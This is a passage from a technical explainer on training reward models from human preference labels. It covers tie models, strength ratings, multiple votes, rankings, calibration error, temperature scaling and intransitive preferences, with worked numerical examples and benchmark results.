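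Wide gaps can be correct, since some pairs have an answer that nearly everyone prefers. If the gaps widen while the held-out loss falls, the model is still learning. A rising held-out loss suggests the model is becoming overconfident, and if held-out accuracy falls too, the model is also getting worse at ranking answers.

Hugging Face's trainer logs the loss, the accuracy and the average gap, labelled the margin. The margin can look modest even when the gaps are too large, because each gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, so pairs the model gets wrong count as negative. Suppose every gap is 3 in size and the model ranks 72% of held-out pairs correctly. The logged margin is only 0.72 × 3 - 0.28 × 3 = 1.32. But a gap of 3 predicts 95% accuracy, and the right size for 72% is 0.94, so the model is overconfident. Averaging the gaps without their signs gives 3, which shows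 the problem.

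## Using labels that say more than which answer won

A label that records only which answer won is the same for a narrow win and a clear one, so the model has to estimate the size of each score gap from agreement across many similar pairs. Teams can also collect some of this information directly by letting judges declare ties, rate how strongly they prefer an answer or rank several answers, or by having several judges vote on the same pair.

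### Ties

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, show a pair from UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, in which both answers give much the same facts about the ballet dancer Ninette de Valois. GPT-4 gave both answers 8.5, but the dataset labels one as chosen, so the plain loss drives the model's scores for them apart, with a push of 0.5 when the gap is zero.

Two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model give ties a probability of their own. Rao and Kupper assumed in 1967 that judges cannot perceive a difference below some threshold α and declare a tie instead. If answer i leads answer j by a score gap g, then

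P(i wins) = sigmoid(g - α) = p_i / (p_i + ν p_j),

P(tie) = (ν² - 1) p_i p_j / ((p_i + ν p_j)(p_j + ν p_i)),

where ν = e^α. Davidson, in 1970, kept Luce's rule that the odds of winning equal the ratio of the strengths, and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

P(i wins) = p_i / (p_i + p_j + 2ν√(p_i p_j)),

P(tie) = 2ν√(p_i p_j) / (p_i + p_j + 2ν√(p_i p_j)).

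The Rao-Kupper model with ν = 1 and the Davidson model with ν = 0 both rule out ties and reduce to the Bradley-Terry model.

When the score gap is zero, the strengths cancel, and the probability of a tie is (ν - 1) / (ν + 1) in Rao and Kupper's model and ν / (1 + ν) in Davidson's. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that evenly matched answers tie half the time, so it sets ν to 3 in the first model and 1 in the second. Each answer wins a quarter of the time. The table gives the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss for the higher-scoring answer with these settings.

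| Score gap | Rao-Kupper: win, tie, loss | Davidson: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.475, 0.415, 0.109 | 0.387, 0.470, 0.143 |
| 2 | 0.711, 0.246, 0.043 | 0.534, 0.393, 0.072 |

The loss for a tied pair is minus the logarithm of the tie probability. Its gradient is zero when the scores are equal, so neither score changes. At a gap of 1.0, the gradient moves the scores closer together, and its size is 0.37 under Rao and Kupper's model and 0.12 under Davidson's.

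A team that wants to keep the plain formula can discard ties or count each as half a win for each answer, which means training on a target of 0.5. Either choice can change the gap the model learns. Suppose A leads B by 1.0 and judges follow one of the two tie models, with the same settings as before.

| How judges behave | Gap learned after discarding ties | Gap learned from half-wins |
|---|---|---|
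| Rao-Kupper | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| Davidson | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If ties are discarded, the sigmoid estimates how often A wins among judges who have a preference. If each tie counts as half a win for each answer, it estimates how often A would win if undecided judges tossed a coin. Judges who have no tie button may choose at random in this way, which can shrink the score gap even in a dataset with no recorded ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) proves that under Rao and Kupper's model, random choices between tied answers always shrink a non-zero gap, by at most log((1 + ν²) / (2ν)). When ν is 3, this limit is 0.51.

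Whether ties are discarded or counted as half-wins seems to matter less for accuracy. *RENEW* (2026) compared the two options while training models to predict what happens next in three simple simulated environments, and neither was consistently better. Forcing a winner is riskier. Chen and colleagues added near-tied pairs, each with a nominal winner, to the training data for direct preference optimisation, and the resulting models translated and summarised worse. Performance did not suffer in this way when they labelled the same pairs as ties and used versions of the method based on the two tie models. Their ties were pairs that an automatic score or an earlier model rated almost equal, so the experiment doesn't show whether ties judged by people would have the same effect.

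Tie models are still used. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) applies Rao and Kupper's tie model to a tournament between arguments written by a language model, with a penalty that stops an undefeated argument's score from growing without limit.

### Strength ratings

Many datasets ask judges whether the chosen answer is "slightly better", "better" or "much better". For Llama 2, a family of language models released in 2023, Meta used these ratings to set a margin m in the loss:

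loss = -log sigmoid(gap - m).

One version used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, from the strongest preference to the weakest. A margin of m shifts the loss curve to the right by m, so a gap of g + m has the loss that a gap of g would have without the margin.

It also moves the best gap. Suppose a fraction p of judges prefer the first answer and the margin favours that answer however each judge votes. The calculation from the previous section applies with g - m in place of g, which gives

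best gap = m + log(p / (1 - p)).

If 73.1% of judges prefer A to B, a margin of 1 raises the best score gap from 1.0 to 2.0. The plain sigmoid then gives A a probability of 0.881, although the judges' split hasn't changed. Subtracting the margin from the gap before applying the sigmoid would give the correct 0.731, but a new pair has no strength rating, so there is no margin to subtract.

In Llama 2's loss, the margin favours whichever answer the judge chose, so dissenting votes reduce the shift in the gap. If every vote on A and B has a margin of 1, the gap that minimises the loss is 1.65, and the plain sigmoid of that gap is 0.839. Sigmoid(gap - m) is also Rao and Kupper's formula for the probability of a win when ties are allowed. Training with a constant margin therefore fits a tie model to data without ties, which is why it overstates the gap.

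Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiply the loss by the strength instead:

loss = -m log sigmoid(gap),

with m equal to 1, 2 or 3. This is like including a "much better" pair three times. If all the votes on a pair are equally strong, the multiplier cancels and the best gap is still the log-odds. The gap changes if one side feels more strongly. Suppose 75% of judges call A "better" and 25% call B "slightly better". A's weighted share is 1.5 / 1.75 = 0.857, so the best gap is 1.79 and not 1.10.

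The two losses also differ in how strongly they keep widening the score gap once the preferred answer is ahead. At a gap of 2, the loss for a plain label has a gradient of magnitude 0.12 with respect to the gap. Multiplying that loss by 3 raises the magnitude to 0.36, while subtracting a margin of 3 from the gap raises it to 0.73.

Other teams turn each rating into a target probability, such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 or 0.65. This is label smoothing with a different amount for each rating, and the score gaps that minimize the loss are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. These gaps are finite, but their accuracy depends on the guess that "much better" means 95%.

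Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, avoid the guess by learning thresholds from the data. Their model extends Rao and Kupper's, with one threshold for each step in strength. Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. At a gap of 1.0, the probability that a judge calls A "much better" is sigmoid(1 - 3) = 0.119. The probability of "better" is sigmoid(1 - 1.5) - sigmoid(1 - 3) = 0.258, and the same subtraction gives 0.245 for "slightly better". A tie has probability 0.195, which leaves 0.182 for all the ratings that favour B. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the judge's rating. If the model can fit every rating, it can keep lowering the loss by enlarging the scores and thresholds together, so the researchers add a penalty on large thresholds.

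### Whether strength ratings improve accuracy

Head-to-head results differ on which method is best. On RewardBench, 70-billion-parameter reward models trained by Wang and colleagues reached 91.5% accuracy with either the plain loss or the margin loss, and 92.7% with the multiplied loss. In another 2024 experiment, Qin, Feng and Yang used GPT-4's strength ratings as margins and gained 1.3 points on one test set and 0.9 on another (*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*).

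Xie and colleagues included both losses as baselines in their 2026 study of nearly identical answers. Compared with plain training, the margin loss lowered average accuracy from 72.2% to 71.2% for their Gemma model and from 74.7% to 74.2% for their Llama model. The multiplied loss barely changed accuracy, giving 72.5% for Gemma and 74.8% for Llama. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models may have overfitted to noisy strength ratings.

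Afsharrad and colleagues tested three base models on two datasets. The table averages their accuracy over the six combinations, in percent.

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Multiplied by strength | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Target probabilities | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Learned thresholds | 78.5 | 63.8 |

Learned thresholds had the best averages, but they came first in only three of the six combinations on RewardBench and four of the six on RM-Bench. The relative order of the margin loss and the multiplied loss reversed between the two benchmarks.

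The learned thresholds had a larger effect on the size of the mistakes. When a plain Bradley-Terry model scored the wrong answer higher, the gap averaged 3.83, compared with 0.50 for the threshold model. Some of that difference probably comes from the training schedule. Both models trained for eight passes through the data, and many passes make the plain loss widen its gaps too far, so a single pass would be a fairer test.

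Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because, according to Lambert, the team saw diminishing improvements after scaling up. Lambert also says that no modification of the plain loss has become standard practice. On this evidence, a team that already has strength ratings might try the multiplier or learned thresholds, but it shouldn't expect to gain more than a point or two of accuracy. The case for the margin loss is weakest, because it distorts the probabilities and its gains are unreliable.

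### Several votes on each pair

If several judges vote on a pair, the share that prefers A can serve as the target. The loss has the same form as in label smoothing, with the observed share in place of a fixed 0.9, so the best gap is the log-odds of the share. If three of four judges prefer A, the best gap is 1.10. Entering the four votes as separate plain labels, each with a quarter of the weight, gives the same loss.

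Majority voting discards the vote split, so three votes to one becomes a win for A, and the gap that best fits that pair becomes infinite. Even when the model averages over many similar pairs, the gap comes out too large. Suppose each judge prefers A with probability 0.731, so the right gap is 1.0. The majority of three judges prefers A with probability 0.822, so a model trained on majority labels learns a gap of 1.53. With five judges it learns 1.95, so adding judges makes the predicted probability less accurate, even though the majority picks the preferred answer more reliably.

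A share from four votes is a rough estimate. With the same judges, all four would prefer A 29% of the time, and they would split evenly 23% of the time. These errors average out over similar pairs because the expected share is 0.731. The best score gap for a unanimous vote is infinite, as it is for a single vote, so early stopping is still useful.

Many teams filter out split votes. Wang and colleagues collected three to five strength ratings per pair, averaged the three most similar and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three ratings were too far apart and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. A standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Much of that rise comes from the filtering itself, which removes disagreement whether it came from careless judges or from answers that were close in quality. The remaining labels are cleaner for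 learning which answer is better, but they give a model no examples of close calls to learn from.

### Rankings of more than two answers

The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the judge picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. For answers in the order 1, 2, ..., K, the probability is the product, over each position k, of

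e^(r_k) / (e^(r_k) + e^(r_(k+1)) + ... + e^(r_K)).

For the order A, B, C, this gives 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. With two answers it is the Bradley-Terry model.

Most teams split rankings into pairs. They keep all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch, so that each prompt contributes to one update per pass, to limit the overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues found. Averaging the losses within a prompt also stops a ranking of nine answers, which makes 36 pairs, from counting six times as much as a ranking of four, which makes six.

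### Indirect signs of strength

People often choose faster when their preference is strong, so a labelling tool can record response time as a sign of strength without asking another question. But some judges are faster than others, and long answers take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares response times only within groups where they should be comparable, such as the labels from one judge.

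Within each group, the method ranks the comparisons from strongest to weakest and puts an anchor with a fixed value of zero last. It then applies the Plackett-Luce formula to the score gaps. Suppose a judge preferred A to C after 1.2 seconds and A to B after 2.3 seconds. The faster choice ranks higher, so the target ranking is the gap between A and C, then the gap between A and B, then the anchor. In the running example these values are 2.0, 1.0 and 0, and the ranking has a probability of 0.486. The anchor makes the loss depend on which answer won, because a chosen answer with the lower score would have a negative gap, which would put it below the anchor and contradict the target ranking. For a group with one comparison, the loss is the ordinary pairwise loss.

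In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% of the data to match plain Bradley-Terry training. Ranking by real response times performed poorly when Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset from 227 crowdworkers with four judgements per pair. The crowdworkers also had to rate the strength of their preferences and justify their choices, which may have obscured how quickly they reached a preference. Ranking by stated strength, "slight" or "clear", improved accuracy on the RewardBench 2 test set by only 0.6 points, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

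Agreement between the four judges worked best. It raised accuracy by 3.0 points, and the method matched plain training with about 30% fewer pairs. This is useful when pairs already have several votes, but it doesn't remove the need to collect those votes. The baseline used plain labels, so training on vote shares might have done as well. The loss also fits the gaps to the order of the comparisons, not just the winners, so there is less reason to read a gap as log-odds.

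The margin can also come from the reward model itself. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sets it according to how much more probability the reward model assigns to the text of the chosen answer than to that of the rejected one. The paper reports a 13% improvement over the Bradley-Terry model in ranking role-play dialogue, though its method also adds unlabelled dialogues to the training data. If the model assigns more probability to the rejected answer, the margin is negative and the label has less effect on training. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but it also slows training on correct labels that contradict the model.

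### What each label costs and when it pays

| Label | Extra cost | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | One more button | Many pairs are close, and the team will use a tie model or discard ties |
| Strength rating | A little time per judgement | Judges share clear definitions of each level |
| Several votes | Two to five times the labelling bill | The size of the gap matters, not just its sign |
| Ranking | More answers to read per prompt | Prompts are scarce or expensive to write |
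| Response time | Almost nothing | Judges answer one simple question at a time |

A tie button can let annotators avoid a hard choice, so Wang and colleagues left it out to make them look closely at small differences.

Judges can also rate each answer separately, which adds information about absolute quality. When Wang and colleagues used the multiplied loss, starting from a model trained on such ratings raised their result from 92.7% to 93.7%. Coarser ratings helped less in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, where adding the labels "good", "normal" and "bad" changed average accuracy by between -0.3 and +0.7 points across four model sizes. Such labels could still help a team set a minimum acceptable score. Separate ratings can't replace comparisons, however. In HelpSteer2, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs whose answers had equal helpfulness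 ratings.

Collecting several votes per pair is the most expensive option. With a budget of 100,000 judgements, a team can label 100,000 pairs once or 25,000 pairs four times. The larger set is usually better for training because it covers more kinds of answer and the model can pool votes across similar pairs. Repeated votes are more useful on a few thousand held-out pairs, where they show how evenly judges split.

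## Testing whether the predicted probabilities can be trusted

Two reward models can rank every pair of answers the same way and still predict very different probabilities. Suppose judges prefer the higher-scoring answer in 73% of pairs. One model gives that answer a probability of 0.55 on every pair, and another gives it 0.99. Both are 73% accurate, but the first is underconfident and the second is badly overconfident.

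Engineers can compare how reliable different models' predicted probabilities are by computing calibration error on held-out pairs, alongside accuracy and average loss. Calibration error is the average difference between the predicted probabilities and how often the predicted preference occurs.

| Probability given to the higher-scoring answer | Accuracy | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
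| 0.55 | 73% | 0.652 | 0.18 |
| 0.73 | 73% | 0.583 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 73% | 1.251 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 (all scores equal) | 50%, with half a point for a tie | 0.693 | 0 |

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same in the first three rows. Calibration error, by contrast, can be zero even for a scorer that gives every answer the same score. Such a scorer predicts 50% for every pair, and the first answer does win half the time if the order within each pair is random.

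The loss reflects both kinds of fault but doesn't separate them. A loss of 0.65 could come from the underconfident model in the first row or from a perfectly calibrated model with an accuracy of 64%. A few confident mistakes can also dominate the loss, since a wrong prediction at a gap of 10 adds about 10 to the sum being averaged. *TUR-DPO* (2026), a paper on policy training, uses the Brier score alongside calibration error. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so no single pair can add more than 1 to the sum.

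### How much accuracy to expect

When judges disagree, no model can match all their votes. InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time. The highest accuracy a model could reach, by always predicting the majority's choice, is between 73%, if judges agree completely on some pairs and guess on the rest, and about 84%, if they split in the same proportion on every pair. InstructGPT's reward models reached 72.4% on labellers from their training data, so they may have had little room to improve.

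In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual votes behind MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000). They measured agreement between judges with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Leaving aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, judges disagreed about the winner on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's.

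Standard reward models trained on these datasets matched individual votes 65% to 68% of the time. These figures aren't comparable to the scores above 90% that some models reach on curated test sets, because curated sets leave out most of the pairs that judges disagree on.

### Measuring calibration

Preference datasets usually list the chosen answer first. If an engineer tests calibration in that order, the first answer always wins, and even a perfectly calibrated model seems wrong whenever it predicts less than 100%. The engineer has to shuffle the answers or count every pair in both orders. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for testing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, counts both orders. In the reversed copy, a prediction of 88% becomes 12% and a win becomes a loss.

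If we count each pair in both orders, the results below 0.5 mirror those above it, so we only need the predictions for the higher-scoring answer, which run from 0.5 to 1. We sort these predictions into bins and compare the average prediction in each bin with how often the higher-scoring answer won. The table shows this comparison for 1,000 invented pairs.

| Predicted probability | Pairs | Average prediction | Observed wins | Difference |
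|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 52% | 0.03 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 150 | 0.65 | 56% | 0.09 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 61% | 0.14 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 250 | 0.85 | 68% | 0.17 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 300 | 0.95 | 78% | 0.17 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, with each bin weighted by its share of the pairs:

ECE = sum over bins of (n_m / N) × |f_m - p_m|.

Here N is the total number of pairs, n_m is the number in bin m, and f_m and p_m are the observed share of wins and the average prediction in that bin. For this table, the ECE is 0.138. Because the model is overconfident in every bin, the ECE equals its average prediction minus its accuracy (0.800 − 0.662). If a model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, this subtraction understates the error.

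Plotting the observed share of wins against the predicted probability shows the type of error. A calibrated model follows the diagonal. *RewardUQ* explains that an overconfident model produces a flatter line, while an underconfident model produces an S-shaped curve. In the table, predictions rise from 0.55 to 0.95, but the observed share rises only from 52% to 78%.

Chance alone produces some calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated model's predictions were spread evenly over these five bins, 1,000 pairs would give an average ECE of about 0.02. Using ten narrower bins would raise it to about 0.03, because each would hold fewer pairs. Counting every pair in both orders doesn't reduce this error, since the reversed copies contain no new information.

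The ECE can also be low because errors cancel out. Suppose answers given a probability of 0.75 win 90% of the time on programming questions and 60% of the time on poetry. With equal numbers of each, they win 75% of the time overall, so they add nothing to the ECE. Engineers who rely on the probabilities for a particular kind of prompt need to test that kind separately.

### Correcting the gaps

If the gaps are too wide by roughly the same factor everywhere, dividing all the scores by a single number, the temperature T, fixes them. This is called temperature scaling. In the running example, A leads C by 2.0, which gives a probability of 0.881. Suppose that on held-out pairs with a gap of 2.0, the higher-scoring answer wins only 70% of the time. The log-odds of 70% are 0.847, so the right temperature is 2.0 / 0.847 = 2.36.

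The scores of A, B and C then become 0.76, 0.34 and -0.08. The probability that a judge prefers A to C falls from 0.881 to 0.700, and the probability for A over B falls from 0.731 to 0.604. The order of the answers and the accuracy stay the same.

Fitting the temperature to all the held-out pairs is safer than fitting it to a single gap. *TUR-DPO* does this for a verifier, a model that estimates whether steps in an argument are correct, by choosing the T with the lowest loss. If we give every pair in the table above its bin's average prediction, the best T is 2.34. It reduces the ECE from 0.138 to less than 0.01 and the loss from 0.707 to 0.621. Before the correction, the model ranked two pairs in three correctly but had a higher loss than a scorer that gives every answer the same score. The engineer should check the result on new pairs, because T was chosen to fit the first set.

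Research on robot control often includes such a factor from the start. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) multiplies the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number that represents how consistently the annotator chooses. Dividing by 2.36 is the same as setting that number to 0.42.

Isotonic regression can correct a model that is overconfident at wide score gaps but accurate at narrow ones, which a single temperature can't. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes it for models that score the steps of a solution. The method fits a function from raw scores to probabilities that never decreases and is flat within each range of scores, so that the average prediction in each range matches the observed rate of success.

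For preference pairs, this flexibility can produce probabilities that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the staircase turns a gap of 1.0 into a probability of 0.65 and a gap of 2.0 into 0.70. If A scores 1.0 above B and B scores 1.0 above C, then A beats B with probability 0.65, B beats C with probability 0.65, and A beats C with probability 0.70. No three Bradley-Terry scores can produce these probabilities, because the first two imply 0.775 for the third. Temperature scaling keeps the rule that odds multiply, so it makes sense to try it first. *TUR-DPO* found it sufficient for most tasks.

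Either correction applies only to judges and answers like those in the held-out set, so the probabilities may be wrong again for the unfamiliar answers that a policy learns to write.

### How well calibrated reward models are

Anthropic published calibration plots for its preference models in its 2022 report on a helpful and harmless assistant. Newer measurements cover many more models. *RewardUQ* trained models from the Qwen 3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, for one pass over the data and tested them on RewardBench. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was mostly below 0.10. This is probably a favourable estimate, because the researchers chose training settings that kept the ECE below 0.05 on validation data. Smaller models' predictions clustered around 0.5, and their more confident predictions were slightly too confident.

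The broadest comparison uses *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to RewardBench. It contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased requests from real users. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Models that led the original benchmark scored at least 20 points lower on this one. The best model in the 2025 results scored 98.4% at recognising answers that stayed on topic but only 66.3% at recognising answers that followed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u".

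Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of the leaderboard's Bradley-Terry reward models in *Calibrated Preference Learning*. They used the Plackett-Luce model to convert each set of four scores into the probability that each answer is the best, then computed the ECE with ten equal bins. Their printed formula divides each raw score by the sum of the four, which could give negative probabilities, so they presumably used the exponentials of the scores.

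Better-calibrated models tended to have higher benchmark scores, though a model could do well on one measure and less well on the other. The relationship was strongest for staying on topic and for safety, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence tracks quality more easily when an answer can be partly off topic than in mathematics, where a small slip makes the whole answer wrong.

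Part of the relationship between accuracy and ECE may come from how ECE is calculated. If a model's score gaps are so wide that it gives one answer a probability near 1 and the other three a probability near 0, its ECE pooled over all four answers is half its error rate: 0.15 at 70% accuracy and 0.10 at 80%. Among very overconfident models, the more accurate ones would have a lower ECE even if none of them had gaps of the right size, so a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a model's probabilities are right.

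Choosing training settings by accuracy can make the predicted probabilities worse. Malik and colleagues found that training for more than one pass over the data sometimes improved accuracy. But extra passes can also widen the score gaps too far, which makes the probabilities too extreme. An engineer who chooses the number of passes by accuracy should therefore measure calibration afterwards.

### Correct answers and preferred answers

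RewardBench 2 tests whether a model picks the correct answer, not whether it predicts the share of people who prefer that answer. Malik and colleagues chose correctness to avoid treating subjective preferences as a standard. Suppose one answer contains a subtle factual error and 75% of people prefer the correct one. A model that predicts people's preferences perfectly gives the correct answer a probability of 0.75. A benchmark made of such pairs would always label the correct answer as the winner, so this model would have an ECE of 0.25 and look underconfident. Widening its score gaps would improve its calibration on the benchmark but make it worse at predicting people's preferences.

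Across 17 reward models trained by Malik and colleagues, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.89 with scores on a benchmark of human preferences. But this only means that the same models tend to do well on both. To check whether a prediction of 0.75 matches the share of people who prefer an answer, an engineer needs human votes, preferably several on each pair.

### Testing the gap between equally good answers

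One part of RewardBench 2 examines the size of the score gaps, using 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model's result combines a test of whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one with a test of whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct ones.

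| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Green | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Violet | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Brown (incorrect) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both of these invented models rank the correct answers above brown. Model 1 also passes the second test, because violet leads brown by 1.2 while the correct answers are only 0.6 apart. Model 2 fails because violet leads brown by only 0.2 while the correct answers are 3.5 apart. It predicts odds of 33 to 1 that a judge prefers red to violet, though both are correct. A policy trained on Model 2's scores would gain far more by replacing violet with red than by replacing a wrong answer with violet.

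The ties test detects score gaps that are out of proportion to one another, which temperature scaling can't fix. It can't detect gaps that are too wide overall, because dividing all of a model's scores by the same number changes neither result. ECE can measure that problem, and temperature scaling can correct it.

Training data made a large difference to this score. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on two preference datasets. The best scored 62.4 on the ties test when trained on the first dataset, 56.0 on the second and 87.6 on both. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 69.1, 71.1 and 76.4. Differences of a few points mean little with only 102 prompts, but the improvement for Qwen is too large to dismiss as chance.

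### Whether a small gap means that judges disagree

When judges split evenly on a pair, the best score gap is zero, so a good reward model should produce smaller gaps on contested pairs than on pairs where judges agree. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models based on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They trained some on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every individual vote. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the answer it scored higher.

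| Dataset and training labels | Agreed pairs | Contested pairs | All pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority | 0.786 | 0.798 | 0.762 | 66.3% |
| MultiPref, every vote | 0.669 | 0.663 | 0.647 | 64.8% |
| HelpSteer2, majority | 0.751 | 0.722 | 0.725 | 68.3% |
| HelpSteer2, every vote | 0.718 | 0.678 | 0.688 | 67.8% |

The models were nearly as confident on contested pairs as on agreed ones, and the first model was slightly more confident. Training on every vote brought the average prediction close to the accuracy. Training on majority labels left it about 10 points too high on MultiPref and 4 points too high on HelpSteer2, which is the overconfidence that majority labels should produce. But training on every vote lowered confidence on both kinds of pair, so it barely helped to distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones.

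The researchers also measured how well the score gap identifies contested pairs, using AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so 0.5 is chance. The four Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.438 and 0.489, slightly worse than chance. Two larger public reward models, tested on MultiPref, scored 0.494 and 0.400. A product team that used a small gap as a warning that users might disagree would have done no better than if it had flagged pairs at random.

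Zhang and colleagues instead give each answer a distribution of scores, with a mean and a standard deviation. The difference between two answers' scores predicts the label. A difference between -0.5 and 0.5 means a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 means a slight preference, and anything larger means a strong one. Training fits the probabilities of these labels to the votes of all the judges.

Suppose the scores of A and B vary independently, with means of 1.8 and 0.8, a gap of 1.0. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the model predicts that 88% of judges prefer A, 12% call it a tie and almost nobody prefers B. With the same gap but standard deviations of 1.5, it predicts that 59% prefer A, 17% call it a tie and 24% prefer B.

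This model identified contested pairs with an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and was about as accurate as the standard models. Another version, which predicts how judges will rate each answer from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2 with slightly lower accuracy. These are modest improvements over chance, and they may partly come from richer labels. The new models learned from ties and strength ratings or from the full set of 1-to-5 ratings, while the Bradley-Terry models learned only which answer won.

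*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* extends the idea by letting the distribution over ratings take any shape. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is the probability that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. If A has half its probability on 1 and half on 5, while B has all of it on 3, the probability that A is preferred is 0.5. Both answers have an average rating of 3, but A's two peaks show that judges disagree about it.

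A model that predicts a whole distribution of ratings still needs a calibration test. The paper's analysis finds that training pushes the chosen answer's distribution towards the highest rating and the rejected answer's towards the lowest. With one vote per pair, the model could therefore become overconfident, much as a model that predicts single scores can. The formula also counts only strictly higher ratings as wins, so it leaves out ties. If A and B both have all their probability on a rating of 3, each beats the other with probability zero, so an engineer has to split the probability of a tie between the two answers before comparing predictions with observed wins.

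## Recognising preferences that one score cannot represent

A model that gives each answer a single score assumes that preferences never run in a circle. If at least half of judges prefer A to B, and at least half prefer B to C, then at least half must prefer A to C. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, describes this condition as one of the least restrictive of its kind. The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that the odds of preferring A to C equal the odds of preferring A to B multiplied by the odds of preferring B to C. Judges' preferences can break this rule without forming a circle.

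### A cycle that looks like ignorance

Suppose 80% of judges prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer C to A. The model matches the first two figures only if A scores log 4 = 1.386 above B and B scores 1.386 above C. A is then 2.773 above C, so the model predicts that 94% of judges prefer A to C, but only 20% do.

If the dataset contains equal numbers of each comparison, the best scores are all equal. Starting from equal scores, the comparisons with B push A's score up by 0.3 on average (0.8 - 0.5), and the comparisons with C push it down by 0.3. The pushes on B and C cancel in the same way, so the scores don't change. Every prediction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693, the same as for a scorer with no information about the answers. A table with a separate probability for each pair would reach a loss of 0.500. An engineer looking only at the loss might decide that the labels were random,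 although judges agree strongly about every pair.

Judges who each have a consistent ranking can produce a cycle when their votes are pooled. If a third of them rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, known since the 18th century. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same two-thirds cycle as an example. Around the cycle, the three log-odds add up to 3 log 2 ≈ 2.08, whereas the gaps between any three scores add up to zero.

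Disagreement between judges with consistent rankings cannot explain the 80% cycle. A judge with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A", so the three shares cannot add up to more than 2. Here they add up to 2.4, so some judges must hold all three preferences. Even a careful judge can do this. For example, a judge may prefer the shorter answer unless the longer one is clearly more accurate. If the answers get longer and slightly more accurate from A to B to C, the judge prefers A to B and B to C for brevity, but prefers C to A because the difference in accuracy is large enough to notice.

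A weak cycle barely shows up in the loss. With two-thirds majorities the floor is 0.637, only 0.057 below the loss from equal scores.

### Mixing judges who disagree

Suppose half the judges follow a Bradley-Terry model in which A's score is 3 higher than B's, and the other half follow one in which A's score is 1 lower. In the first group, 95.3% prefer A, and in the second, 26.9% do. Across all judges, 61.1% prefer A, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.45. The average of the two groups' gaps is 1.0, which would predict 73.1%.

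The pooled gap is smaller because the sigmoid flattens. Once nearly everyone in a group prefers A, a stronger preference adds almost no votes. If the first group's gap rose from 3 to 10, the average gap would rise to 4.5, but the pooled gap would reach only 0.55.

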